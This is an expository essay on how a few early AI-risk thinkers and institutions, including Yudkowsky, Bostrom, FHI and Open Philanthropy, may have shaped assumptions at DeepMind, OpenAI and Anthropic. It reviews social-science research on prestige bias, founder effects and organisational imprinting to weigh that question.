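# How a few founding thinkers shaped the assumptions built into frontier AI labs

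## The thinkers, the labs and the question

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are Google DeepMind (founded in 2010 as DeepMind), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021). For about ten years before DeepMind opened, a small circle of writers and researchers argued, often on mailing lists and blogs, about what would happen once machines became more intelligent than people. The labs now take some of that circle's claims for granted. The question is how a few people and the small institutions they founded brought this about.

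### The people

The circle had forerunners. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems and their abilities grow very fast. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected machines with human-level ability within a few decades.

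Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who left school as a teenager and taught himself, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to hasten the arrival of a machine more intelligent than people. Within a few years he concluded that such a machine would probably be lethal unless someone first worked out how to control its goals. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Yudkowsky's excitement about AI "had turned to terror". Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky published hundreds of essays on reasoning, probability and AI, which his readers call the Sequences. The rationalist community formed around his writings and the forum LessWrong.

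Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who also studied physics and computational neuroscience. In the 1990s he and Yudkowsky both belonged to the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically extend human lives and abilities. Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary. In 2002 he published a paper on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. His 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* is about how a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in practically all cognitive tasks, might arise and why its makers might lose control of it. He also devised the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI given the job of making paperclips turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky had no academic post, and Ough treats his research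 with Bostrom as the point at which Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia.

Shane Legg, a New Zealander, was working as a software engineer when he read Kurzweil's book. He came away predicting a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, a forecast he still held when TIME interviewed him in 2023. He took it seriously enough to start a PhD in 2003, wrote a thesis titled *Machine Super Intelligence*, and in 2010 founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a fellow researcher at University College London. Google bought the company in 2014. Legg and his former boss, Ben Goertzel, also helped popularise the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, and Legg came up with it independently in 2002.

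OpenAI followed in December 2015, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk launched it as a nonprofit. In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) described a dinner that July where guests discussed whether a new AGI project could compete with DeepMind.

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or users intend. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, credits him with foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Christiano later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing frontier models. He joined the Foundation's board in 2026.

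Holden Karnofsky came to AI from charity work. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors who want their money to do as much good as possible. Effective altruism is a movement with the same aim, and many of its members give priority to AI risk. Karnofsky then co-founded and ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and sat for a time on OpenAI's board. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where, as Fortune (2025) reported, he works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the profile *Holden Karnofsky* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

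Daniela's brother Dario Amodei, a physicist by training, led research at OpenAI before the siblings and five colleagues left to found Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to several former employees, the group left mainly because its members thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some of these employees also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and a month later its market value was near $1 trillion.

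### The institutions

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was a small nonprofit funded by donations. In 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. By then it had long since dropped its plan to build a superintelligence and was doing mathematical research on how to make one safe.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) gave the subject a base at Oxford. In 2005 James Martin, who had made his money in information technology, gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Bostrom had made his case to the university's development office, and according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a small portion of the gift paid for a centre devoted to what Bostrom called "big-picture questions". In his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's first researchers,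 puts Martin's initial funding at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, which supported three researchers besides the director.

The early work of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was largely on the ethics of human enhancement. AI was one danger among several until Bostrom, who had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, found that its chapter on AI was growing too large. That chapter became *Superintelligence*. After the book was published, Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant alone was ten times the institute's starting funds. At its peak, FHI had about 40 staff, who worked on AI safety, AI governance, pandemics and the ethics of the far future.

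FHI's relationship with Oxford then broke down. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, much of the 2018 grant stayed unspent, and the university closed FHI on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" but admits that his account is not impartial. Ough also quotes a former colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

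LessWrong also has roots in FHI. In November 2006 the institute helped start Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Yudkowsky wrote many of the Sequences before he launched LessWrong as a separate forum in 2009. Overcoming Bias later became the personal blog of the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI associate.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion to causes including malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and housing policy. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its AI grants from 2015 and claims to have "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety. This overstates its role, since MIRI and FHI were years older and Ough credits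 Musk with the first major funding. But it has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety since 2015.

Effective altruism changed over time. Toby Ord, an FHI philosopher and one of the movement's founders, first focused on poverty in the developing world. He and many others in the movement later took up longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority today, or even the main one. In 2021 FHI moved into a building it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

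### The timeline

| Year | Ideas and the institutions behind them | Labs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute | |
| 2002 | Bostrom publishes his paper on existential risks; Legg arrives at the term AGI | |
| 2003 | Bostrom describes the paperclip maximiser | |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford | |
| 2006 | Overcoming Bias starts | |
| 2007 | Karnofsky co-founds GiveWell | |
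| 2008 | Bostrom co-edits *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with chapters by Yudkowsky | |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky launches LessWrong; Ord co-founds Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income | |
| 2010 | | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI | |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Google buys DeepMind |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy starts to fund AI safety | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Musk launch OpenAI |
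| 2017 | Open Philanthropy becomes independent of GiveWell | Christiano starts to lead alignment research at OpenAI |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy makes its £13.3 million grant to FHI | OpenAI publishes its charter |
| 2020 | Ord publishes *The Precipice*, on existential risk | |
| 2021 | Christiano founds the Alignment Research Center | Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic |
| 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
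| 2023 | | Google merges DeepMind with its Google Brain group to form Google DeepMind |
| 2024 | Oxford closes FHI | |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving | Karnofsky joins Anthropic |
| 2026 | | Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation's board; Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq exchange |

The dates limit what anyone can claim about influence. *Superintelligence* came out four years after DeepMind was founded, so it cannot have shaped that founding, although earlier papers by Bostrom and Yudkowsky could have. Nearly all of this literature was available to the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic. But publishing an idea first does not prove influence. Legg, for example, traces his forecast to Kurzweil.

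### What counts as an assumption

An assumption here means a claim that a lab acts on without re-examining whether it is true. OpenAI's mission rests on one. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed itself to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Adopting that mission requires accepting that such systems are possible, and the mission makes little sense unless someone is likely to build them. OpenAI called the timeline uncertain but did not hedge about whether AGI would come.

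The claim has outlasted much of the wording that once surrounded it. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared the versions in the company's tax filings and found that OpenAI had cut the text to a single sentence in the 2024 filing, which still mentions AGI but no longer mentions safety. That sentence now has legal force, since directors must consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions under the terms on which two state attorneys general let OpenAI restructure, according to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026). The emphasis can still shift, however. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a news report from heise online, describes new principles from Altman that focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

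Anthropic's legal purpose does not mention AGI. The company's 2021 certificate of incorporation (also quoted in Willison 2026) commits it to developing advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In later versions the aim is "the long term benefit of humanity". That sounds longtermist, but "long term" is also ordinary English, and the phrase alone doesn't show who chose it or why.

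A belief can be influential without being an assumption. Around 2019 Open Philanthropy set up a team to investigate the beliefs behind its choice of causes. Joe Carlsmith, who came to lead the team, recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) a summary of the hypotheses it was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Open Philanthropy was not simply assuming these hypotheses, since it paid people to check them, though by then it had been making grants in the area for about four years.

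### The question

Claims like these may have passed from a few people into the labs in three ways. The founders and their staff may have read the arguments, considered the objections and found the arguments good. They may have copied people whom others visibly admired, which is prestige bias. Or the field may have kept the views of its first few members because it grew almost entirely from them, which is a founder effect. These explanations can all be partly right, and they are hard to tell apart from outside. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. That fits all three explanations, since such people had probably read the arguments, admired the people who made them and arrived early.

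The answer will not settle whether the claims are true. Legg got his forecast of human-level machines by 2028 from a popular book, and for years most AI researchers dismissed it. Neither fact determines whether the forecast is right, because that depends on how the technology develops.

An idea with an ugly origin can still be right. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologized for a 1996 email in which he had told the Extropians that black people were less intelligent than white people. Critics, among them the writer Émile Torres, took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism. Oxford investigated and told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist. Even if the critics were right about the motive, they would still need to answer the arguments for longtermism, because a person's motives and brilliance don't determine whether their arguments are sound.

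How people came to hold a belief affects how much weight their agreement deserves. If a hundred researchers each worked through an argument and accepted it, their agreement is evidence that the argument is good. But if ninety-nine of them took the conclusion from the hundredth, their agreement is little more evidence than one person's opinion.

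## Prestige bias: copying people whom others admire

Prestige bias is one way that ninety-nine researchers could come to adopt the hundredth's conclusion. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White developed the theory to explain why people freely respect someone who has no power over them. People give time, favours and sometimes goods to those they respect, so this tendency should have evolved only if they get something back. Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argued in *The evolution of prestige* that they get information.

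### The theory

The theory assumes that learners can tell, at least roughly, who is good at something. Working out alone how to hunt or which plants heal is slow and risky. Someone who copies a skilled hunter avoids much of that time and risk, and does better than someone who copies a person at random.

To copy a hunter well, a learner has to be near the hunter, watch closely and ask questions, and the hunter can refuse. Learners therefore show deference in exchange for access by praising the hunter, offering help and excusing the hunter from some duties that everyone else has. As a result, the most skilled people receive the most respect.

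Newcomers can see who gets this respect, and copying those people is called prestige bias. Luck decides much of what a hunter brings home, and even the best hunter can go a long time without a large kill, so ranking hunters by results would take a long record. Noticing whom everyone else watches and listens to is much quicker.

Newcomers also can't easily tell what makes a hunter successful. It might be the bow, the tracking or even sleeping well. Henrich and Gil-White therefore expected people to copy admired people's habits broadly, including useless ones such as wearing a magic charm, and to listen to them on subjects outside their expertise.

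The shortcut of copying admired people depends on early learners having judged skill for themselves, which makes their respect evidence of skill. If most people instead gave respect because others already did, a newcomer who follows them learns very little about who is skilled.

### How it differs from other kinds of influence

Several other processes can also leave a group agreeing with one of its members. Suppose a researcher adopts a colleague's forecast about AI:

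| Process | What the researcher goes by | Example of a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige bias | Other people's attention and respect | Everyone in the field reads this colleague |
| Success bias | Results | The colleague's earlier forecasts came true |
| Conformity | How common the view is | Most of the office holds it |
| Content bias | The idea itself | The forecast is vivid and easy to remember |
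| Dominance | Fear | The colleague decides who keeps their job |

Conformity, in the strict sense used here, means adopting the majority view more often than random copying would produce. If 60% of a group holds a view, someone who copies a random member has a 60% chance of adopting it, and a conformist has a higher chance. Prestige bias can work against conformity, since people may copy one admired dissenter instead of the majority.

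Dominance and prestige both bring high rank. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) defines dominance as the use of force and intimidation to induce fear, and prestige as the sharing of expertise to gain respect. One person can have both. Employees may admire a chief executive who can also fire them, and an outsider who hears them agree with the executive can't tell whether they do so out of respect or fear.

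Content bias covers anything about an idea that helps it spread, not only good arguments. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser may have spread because the reasoning behind it is sound, because people remember a planet turned into paperclip factories, or both.

### Whom people ask for advice

In *On the nature of cultural transmission networks*, Henrich and Broesch (2011) tested the theory in three villages on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where people live mainly by fishing and gardening. In 2006 interviewers asked villagers who the best fishers and yam growers were and who knew most about medicinal plants. In 2008 they asked the villagers whom they would go to for advice on each subject. The two-year gap made it unlikely that people were just repeating their earlier answers.

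The main analysis covered all 4,160 possible pairings of an advice-seeker with an adviser among about 65 people in two of the villages. If a villager had named someone among the best spear fishers, the odds of going to that person for fishing advice (the chance of going divided by the chance of not going) were 9.9 times as high. The figure was 7.3 for yam growing and 25 for medicinal plants. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, schooling, kinship and village.

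So far this is mostly success bias, or at least bias towards people who seem successful. To look for prestige bias, Henrich and Broesch checked whether a reputation in one subject made people more likely to be asked for advice in another, and it did. A reputation for growing yams multiplied the odds of being asked about fishing by 2.2 and about medicinal plants by 2.5, and a reputation for spear fishing multiplied the odds of being asked about yams by 2.4.

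The spillover had limits. Skill at fishing did not raise a person's standing on medicinal plants. Schooling carries general prestige in Fiji, yet someone with ten years of it was about 30 times less likely to be asked about fishing than someone with none. Henrich and Broesch guess, "wildly" by their own account, that influence passes between subjects that seem alike, such as yams and fishing, which are both men's work, or yams and medicines, which are both plants.

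The villagers only partly agreed on whom to ask. The networks scored between 16% and 41% on a scale where 0% means everyone is chosen equally often and 100% means everyone chooses the same person.

The interviews recorded whom people said they would ask, not whom they actually learned from. In *Prestige-biased social learning*, a review of the research that followed the 2001 theory, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) also object to treating success in another subject as a measure of prestige. Henrich and Gil-White had mostly described prestige as limited to one field, although they contradicted themselves on this.

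### Whether the admired are really skilled

Copying respected people is useful only if they know what they are doing. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* takes the Fijian results to suggest that people commonly copy those who seem successful rather than those who are. For fishing, perceived and actual success were closely matched. Villagers' rankings of fishers had a correlation of 0.84 with the fishers' measured efficiency, based on more than 1,700 fish weighed over six years. Henrich and Broesch had no such measurements for yams or medicinal plants.

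Evidence from elsewhere is patchier. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that among the Hadza of Tanzania, a hunter's reputation predicted his aim, how strongly he could draw a bow and his knowledge of animal calls, but not his eyesight. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, one team found no link between men's prestige and their knowledge of medicinal plants. That study is hard to interpret because the team asked villagers to name "important" men, and 72% of the answers were about men with formal positions.

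A second team found that good Tsimane hunters had their neighbours' respect but no extra influence at village meetings. That influence came from schooling and fluent Spanish. Hunting was becoming less important in the village, and the team suspected that hunters were still respected because hunting had once mattered more.

Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that nobody can yet say convincingly whether prestigious people tend to be more skilled. Most studies measured prestige poorly, or measured a reputation for skill instead of skill itself. They also find only mixed support for the central claim that people prefer to copy prestigious people. Ethnographies contain little evidence of this preference, though earlier anthropologists may not have been looking for it.

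The review's most convincing experiment is by Atkisson and colleagues, whose participants designed virtual arrowheads on a computer and could copy other people's designs. Participants saw how long four others had supposedly spent looking at each design. The computer generated these times at random, so they were unrelated to quality, but people still preferred to copy the designs with the longest times. In the last of three rounds, they could also see each design's score. They should then have ignored the viewing times, but they relied on times and scores about equally. This is a single study, and two rounds of practice with the viewing times may have trained people to use them.

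### Prestige against content

Even if people copy those whom others admire, the effect could be small compared with the appeal of the ideas. Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) measured both effects in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*. Their 163 participants, from Britain and the United States, each listened to two invented creation stories. One was told in a prestigious accent, Received Pronunciation (the traditional accent of educated southern England). The other was told in a less prestigious accent, from the West Country for British listeners and from the inland South for Americans. After a five-minute memory game, the participants retold the story aloud, and the researchers checked which of its roughly 270 statements they had remembered.

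People remembered about 14% of the statements. The prestigious accent multiplied the odds of remembering a statement by 1.16. Content made much more difference. Content about survival, such as food or predators, multiplied the odds by 1.86, and biologically impossible events multiplied them by 7.56. The effects of unpleasant emotions and social life fell between those two. The accent mattered most for statements with none of these kinds of content.

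The largest number is probably too large, because many of the impossible events were repetitive. In one story, spiders turn into other animals four times in a row.

The experiment is also a weak test of the 2001 theory. An accent is a trait of the speaker, whereas Henrich and Gil-White's newcomers watch how other people treat someone. The experiment also measured whether people remembered a story, not whether they believed it. Still, other research supports its finding. Acerbi and Tehrani, whose experiment Jiménez and Mesoudi discuss, found that people didn't like a quotation more when it was attributed to someone famous. The review *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* reports that recent research finds content at least as important as context, which includes who is speaking.

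Expertise may not make people immune to prestige. Verpooten and Dewitte showed portraits to laypeople and art experts, and told some of them that the pictures belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Laypeople preferred the more attractive faces and paid little attention to the museum. The experts liked pictures more when they believed the museum owned them, because this belief raised their admiration for the artists. Taste in art has no right answers, so the result may not carry over to questions of fact.

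### Whether a special bias is needed

Even without an inborn bias, a sensible person might pay attention to whom others respect. Someone who wants fishing advice and doesn't know who fishes well has a reason to ask the fisher everyone recommends. In *Rethinking prestige bias*, Chellappoo (2020) argues that the theory of prestige bias explains nothing new unless people copy the admired more than their own goals would justify, for example by copying them automatically or on subjects where admiration is a poor guide.

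People often don't copy those whom others admire, or copy them only in some things. In one experiment, three- and four-year-olds saw bystanders watch one adult and ignore another. The children then shared the watched adult's preferences, but only for the kind of item, food or artefacts, that the bystanders had watched her choose. When Brand and Mesoudi asked existing community groups to pick a member to represent them in a task, the groups chose based on performance, not prestige. Chellappoo adds that many people admired Stephen Hawking, but only a few physicists would have wanted to copy what he did.

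Jiménez and Mesoudi respond to such findings by adding conditions. They expect prestige bias when a task is hard, when it matters to the learner, and when prestige is correlated with success. Chellappoo answers that each added condition brings the theory closer to describing what a goal-directed person would do anyway.

Chellappoo also thinks some of the experiments are circular. In the arrowhead study, "prestige" meant that others had looked at a design for longer, which is the cue people use, according to the theory. Chellappoo compares this to defining depression as low serotonin and then testing whether the two are linked.

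Defenders of the theory can point to the last arrowhead round. People who only wanted a high score could see the scores and still used the viewing times, though they may have assumed that the times gave them extra information. Chellappoo also concedes that some other evidence favours a real bias. Users of the website Reddit rated social influence low among their reasons for voting on posts, yet earlier work had found that fake upvotes attract real ones. If people don't notice this influence, they are unlikely to be weighing it up. Another study found that five-year-olds copied pointless actions more from their head teacher than from a stranger. A later experiment with unfamiliar adults found no effect of prestige, so the children may have copied the head teacher because of her or his authority.

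Explaining how beliefs reached AI labs does not require settling much of this dispute. A researcher who adopts a view because respected people hold it has not weighed the argument. This is true whether the researcher deferred by instinct or calculation, and even if deferring was reasonable. The two accounts do differ on how people respond to better evidence. A goal-directed learner should drop an admired source when better evidence appears, while someone with an automatic bias may keep following it.

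### How many voices are left

When many people prefer the same few sources, a large group can end up relying on very little independent judgement. Suppose that a learner estimates when AGI will arrive by averaging the opinions of eleven people. One admired thinker gets a weight of 0.5 and the ten others get 0.05 each, so the weights add up to 1. The effective number of voices is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights:

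1 / (0.5² + 10 × 0.05²) = 1 / 0.275 ≈ 3.6

If all eleven opinions are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the learner's weighted average is only as accurate as a plain average of 3.6 opinions. Its typical error is about 1.7 times what it would be with equal weights.

The lopsided weights are still the best possible if the admired thinker's typical error is about a third of everyone else's, again assuming independent errors. But a learner who goes only by respect hasn't checked whether the thinker is that accurate.

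The problem is worse if each of the other ten has already based half of their opinion on the admired thinker's. The thinker's real weight then rises to 0.75 and the effective number of voices falls to about 1.8, though the learner would still think they had consulted eleven people.

*Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026) examines how this concentration arises. The study combined models and long-run simulations with an online experiment in which 800 people, in 80 groups of ten, did quick perceptual tasks and could copy a teammate's answer (described in Hoodline's *ASU Tempe Study Exposes Why Phoenix Keeps Falling for Experts*, 2026). It found that even a small bias towards prestige can shift influence over a group's decisions towards a few people. An abstract for the Cultural Evolution Society Conference 2024, apparently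 about an earlier version of the work, reports that how strongly people respond to prestige can, by itself, determine whether a population becomes egalitarian, oligarchic or autocratic.

Morgan and colleagues see a benefit in this. Morgan told ASU News for *From leadership to influencers* (2026) that good leaders are hard to find, so people watch whom others defer to and tend to defer to the same people. If the group has found its best member, everyone gains from listening to that person.

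### What to expect among experts

The theory predicts that prestige will matter most where results are slow to appear or hard to judge. In the two Fijian villages, people favored older advisers on yams and medicinal plants. They showed no such preference on fishing once the analysis allowed for success, which everyone could see in the catch. By the same logic, AI researchers are likely to judge a training method by whether it works, since they can test it, and to rely more on reputation for claims about what a superintelligence would want, which they can't test.

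Prestige in one subject should also bring influence in neighbouring ones. Yudkowsky won many readers with essays on reasoning and probability, and the theory predicts that those readers would give his views on AI extra weight. Some of that extra weight may be sensible, since good reasoning helps with most subjects.

Respect may also lag behind a fast-changing field, as it seems to have done for the Tsimane hunters. People who became respected before large language models existed could stay influential on questions that now require other skills. If they also founded the field, their views have a separate advantage because they came first.

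It is harder to predict whom newcomers will copy. The 2001 theory suggests that they should rely heavily on prestige because they know so little. But Henrich has also proposed a two-stage model in which people first learn from those close at hand and later seek out admired experts. If so, a new employee at a lab may learn more from nearby colleagues than from Bostrom.

Studies of villages and laboratory tasks are an uncertain guide to how prestige works among AI researchers. Nobody in the two main Fijian villages named an adviser from outside their own group of related clans, while a researcher can read anyone's work. A hunter can send a learner away, but readers could study Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's published arguments without showing anyone deference. People may still exchange deference for access in hiring, mentoring and grants, where personal relationships still matter.

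Experts also gain respect by finding mistakes in admired people's work, which gives them a reason to resist prestige that a Fijian yam grower may not have. The laboratory participants were mostly children or members of the public, who spent a short time on arrowheads, quotations or invented stories. None of these experiments measured whether a trained person accepts an argument's conclusion because of who made the argument.

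## Founder effects: how a small first group fixes later beliefs

The founders of a field can shape its beliefs even if nobody especially admires them. If none of the first members has a certain doubt or knows of an alternative, later members may never hear of it. The idea of a founder effect comes from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who used it in the 1940s to explain why island animals can differ so much from their mainland relatives.

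### The arithmetic of small groups

A few birds that colonise an island carry only some of the mainland's genetic variants. Their descendants inherit that smaller set, even if the missing variants would have helped them. This can happen by chance, without natural selection.

The same reasoning works for opinions. Suppose a fraction p of a wider field holds a view, and N founders come from that field independently and at random. Each founder lacks the view with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all of them lack it is:

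(1 − p)^N

If 10% of the field holds the view, the chance that no founder holds it is 0.43 for a group of eight and 0.12 for a group of twenty. The group needs 29 people before that chance falls below 5%. The formula gives 0.73 for DeepMind's three founders and 0.48 for Anthropic's seven.

If the field has five unrelated views, each held by 10% of its members, a founding group of eight has a 94% chance of lacking at least one of them. Small groups can also overrepresent a view. For each of the five views, there is a 19% chance that two or more of the eight founders hold it, which would make it at least two and a half times as common among them as in the field.

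### Where the analogy breaks

Founders choose one another. If 10% of a field holds a view, eight members picked at random have a 43% chance of all lacking it. If the eight are friends from a social circle where only 2% hold it, the chance rises to 85%. People may also join forces because they share an unusual belief. Three members picked at random would all hold the 10% view only once in a thousand draws. But DeepMind's three founders set out to build AGI when few researchers took it seriously, and they would hardly have started the company together without agreeing on that. A lab's founding beliefs are therefore often the reason the group exists rather than an accident of who was in it.

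Ideas also come back more easily than genes. A gene variant missing from an island population returns only through a mutation or a new arrival, whereas an opinion missing at a lab can return when one employee reads a book.

A founder effect lasts only if something keeps the missing view out of the organisation or stops it from spreading there. Otherwise, hiring can erase the effect. Suppose 10% of people in a field hold a view, but none of an organisation's eight founders does. If the founders hire 92 people at random from the field, about nine of the recruits will hold the view, so its share in the organisation will nearly match its share in the field. But if the founders are only a fifth as likely to hire someone who holds the view as someone who doesn't, about two of the recruits will hold it.

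### Imprinting

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations take on features of the period in which they start and often keep them for decades. He suggested that these features may last because they still work well, because people with a stake in them defend them, or because the organisation faces too little competition to need new ones.

In 2013 Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik turned this into a more general definition of imprinting. An organisation takes on features that reflect its surroundings during a short period when it is unusually open to influence, and it keeps them after the surroundings change. Marquis and Tilcsik said such periods can recur, for instance during an upheaval. By that account, Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 could have left its own imprint.

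The last part of the definition makes imprinting hard to demonstrate at a lab. DeepMind has believed since 2010 that AGI is possible, but the evidence for that belief has become much stronger since then, so imprinting isn't needed to explain why the lab still holds it. A belief that stayed the same while the evidence for it weakened would be a better sign of imprinting.

### The Stanford study of young firms

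Researchers at Stanford looked for imprinting in Silicon Valley. They identified 676 technology firms that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees (Baron, Burton and Hannan, *The Road Taken*, 1996). They approached 250 of these, and 100 took part. Later rounds brought the total to more than 170.

Interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether they had started out with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. The researchers classified the answers by what was supposed to keep employees at the firm (affection for it, interesting work or money), what the firm looked for in recruits, and how it coordinated work. The most common blueprint, which 34% of founders had, relied on interesting work, hiring for specific skills, and informal control by colleagues. Another 13% wanted a "commitment"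 firm, with family-like bonds and recruits who fitted the culture.

Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, report that the founder's blueprint predicted how much management and administration a firm had at the time of the interviews, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not. This is the study's best evidence that founders have a lasting influence. It also makes it less likely that founders had adjusted their memories to fit the present, because the chief executive's account should then have been at least as good a predictor.

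The blueprints often changed. Only 44% of firms had the same blueprint on all three points at both times. The share was 57% where a founder was still in charge and 23% where someone else was, though the 57% may be too high because some founders answered both questions.

Firms that had changed their blueprint had higher staff turnover, according to the researchers' data on 101 firms between 1991 and 1995. Their simplest model predicts turnover of about 7% a year for a firm with an unchanged blueprint and about 21% for one that had changed on all three points. (Baron and colleagues give a gap of only 3.9 percentage points because they squared the difference between two square roots, instead of squaring each root before subtracting.) The effect hardly shrank when they allowed for the firm's age, size, funding and changes of chief executive. Most of the extra departures seem to have been among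 long-serving employees, who had joined under the old blueprint.

The researchers could not date the changes, so high turnover might have led firms to change their blueprints. A follow-up study, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), avoided this problem by tracking 154 of the firms from after the interviews until June 2001. By then, 28 had failed. Changing the blueprint tripled the rate at which surviving firms failed. Bringing in a chief executive from outside made no appreciable difference.

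Financial trouble could still explain part of this result. Hannan told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that firms often changed how they managed employees in order to cut costs, and interviews suggested that investors sometimes pushed for this when money was short. A firm short of money is more likely to fail anyway. The analysis controlled for revenue and venture capital, but these are rough measures of financial trouble.

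Baron and colleagues studied management and did not ask founders what they believed about technology or the future. A lab could keep its founders' ideas about hiring and drop their forecasts. But hiring can also preserve beliefs. The researchers expected that the longer a firm's first leaders stayed, the more they would have filtered out employees who did not fit, so fewer people would leave. Turnover was slightly lower in firms whose first leaders stayed longer, but the difference was too uncertain to be strong evidence.

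### How a movement recruits

A company's founders can hire people who agree with them, but the founders of a research field have to attract followers, often while established researchers object. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, try to explain when they succeed. A movement in their sense is a collective effort to pursue a research programme that others in the field resist. They argue that it is more likely to get going and last if:

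- respected people are unhappy with the direction of their field;
- the movement can offer jobs, money and prestige;
- its members have places to meet and recruit, such as university departments and conferences; and
- they present their ideas in a way that appeals to others in the field.

Work on AI risk partly fits this theory. Bostrom's position at Oxford brought prestige, James Martin's gift brought money, and FHI and LessWrong gave people somewhere to meet. But Yudkowsky had no standing in academic AI, and he found his followers through a blog. In 2014, MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, interviewed Frickel about the theory for the institute's website (*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*).

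Under this theory, a narrow first group might recruit a narrow second one. Joining a movement that most of the field rejects can damage a career, so early members are likely to be people who already find its ideas convincing. If the movement succeeds, those members decide who gets its jobs and who speaks at its conferences.

Frickel and Gross illustrated their theory with selected cases, so it is more a set of hypotheses than a tested result. It also addresses why movements gain support, not whether their ideas are right.

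### What happens when a star scientist dies

If leading figures keep alternatives out of a field, the field should open up once they are gone. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, whose title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win acceptance because their opponents die.

They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. The median age at death was 61. They took the papers from each scientist's last five years and used a database's similarity measure to find related papers by any author. They treated each cluster of related papers as a small subfield. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

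After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years the increase had made up for the decline. The extra papers were disproportionately ones that became heavily cited. The number of papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Most of the additional authors had done little or no work in the subfield before.

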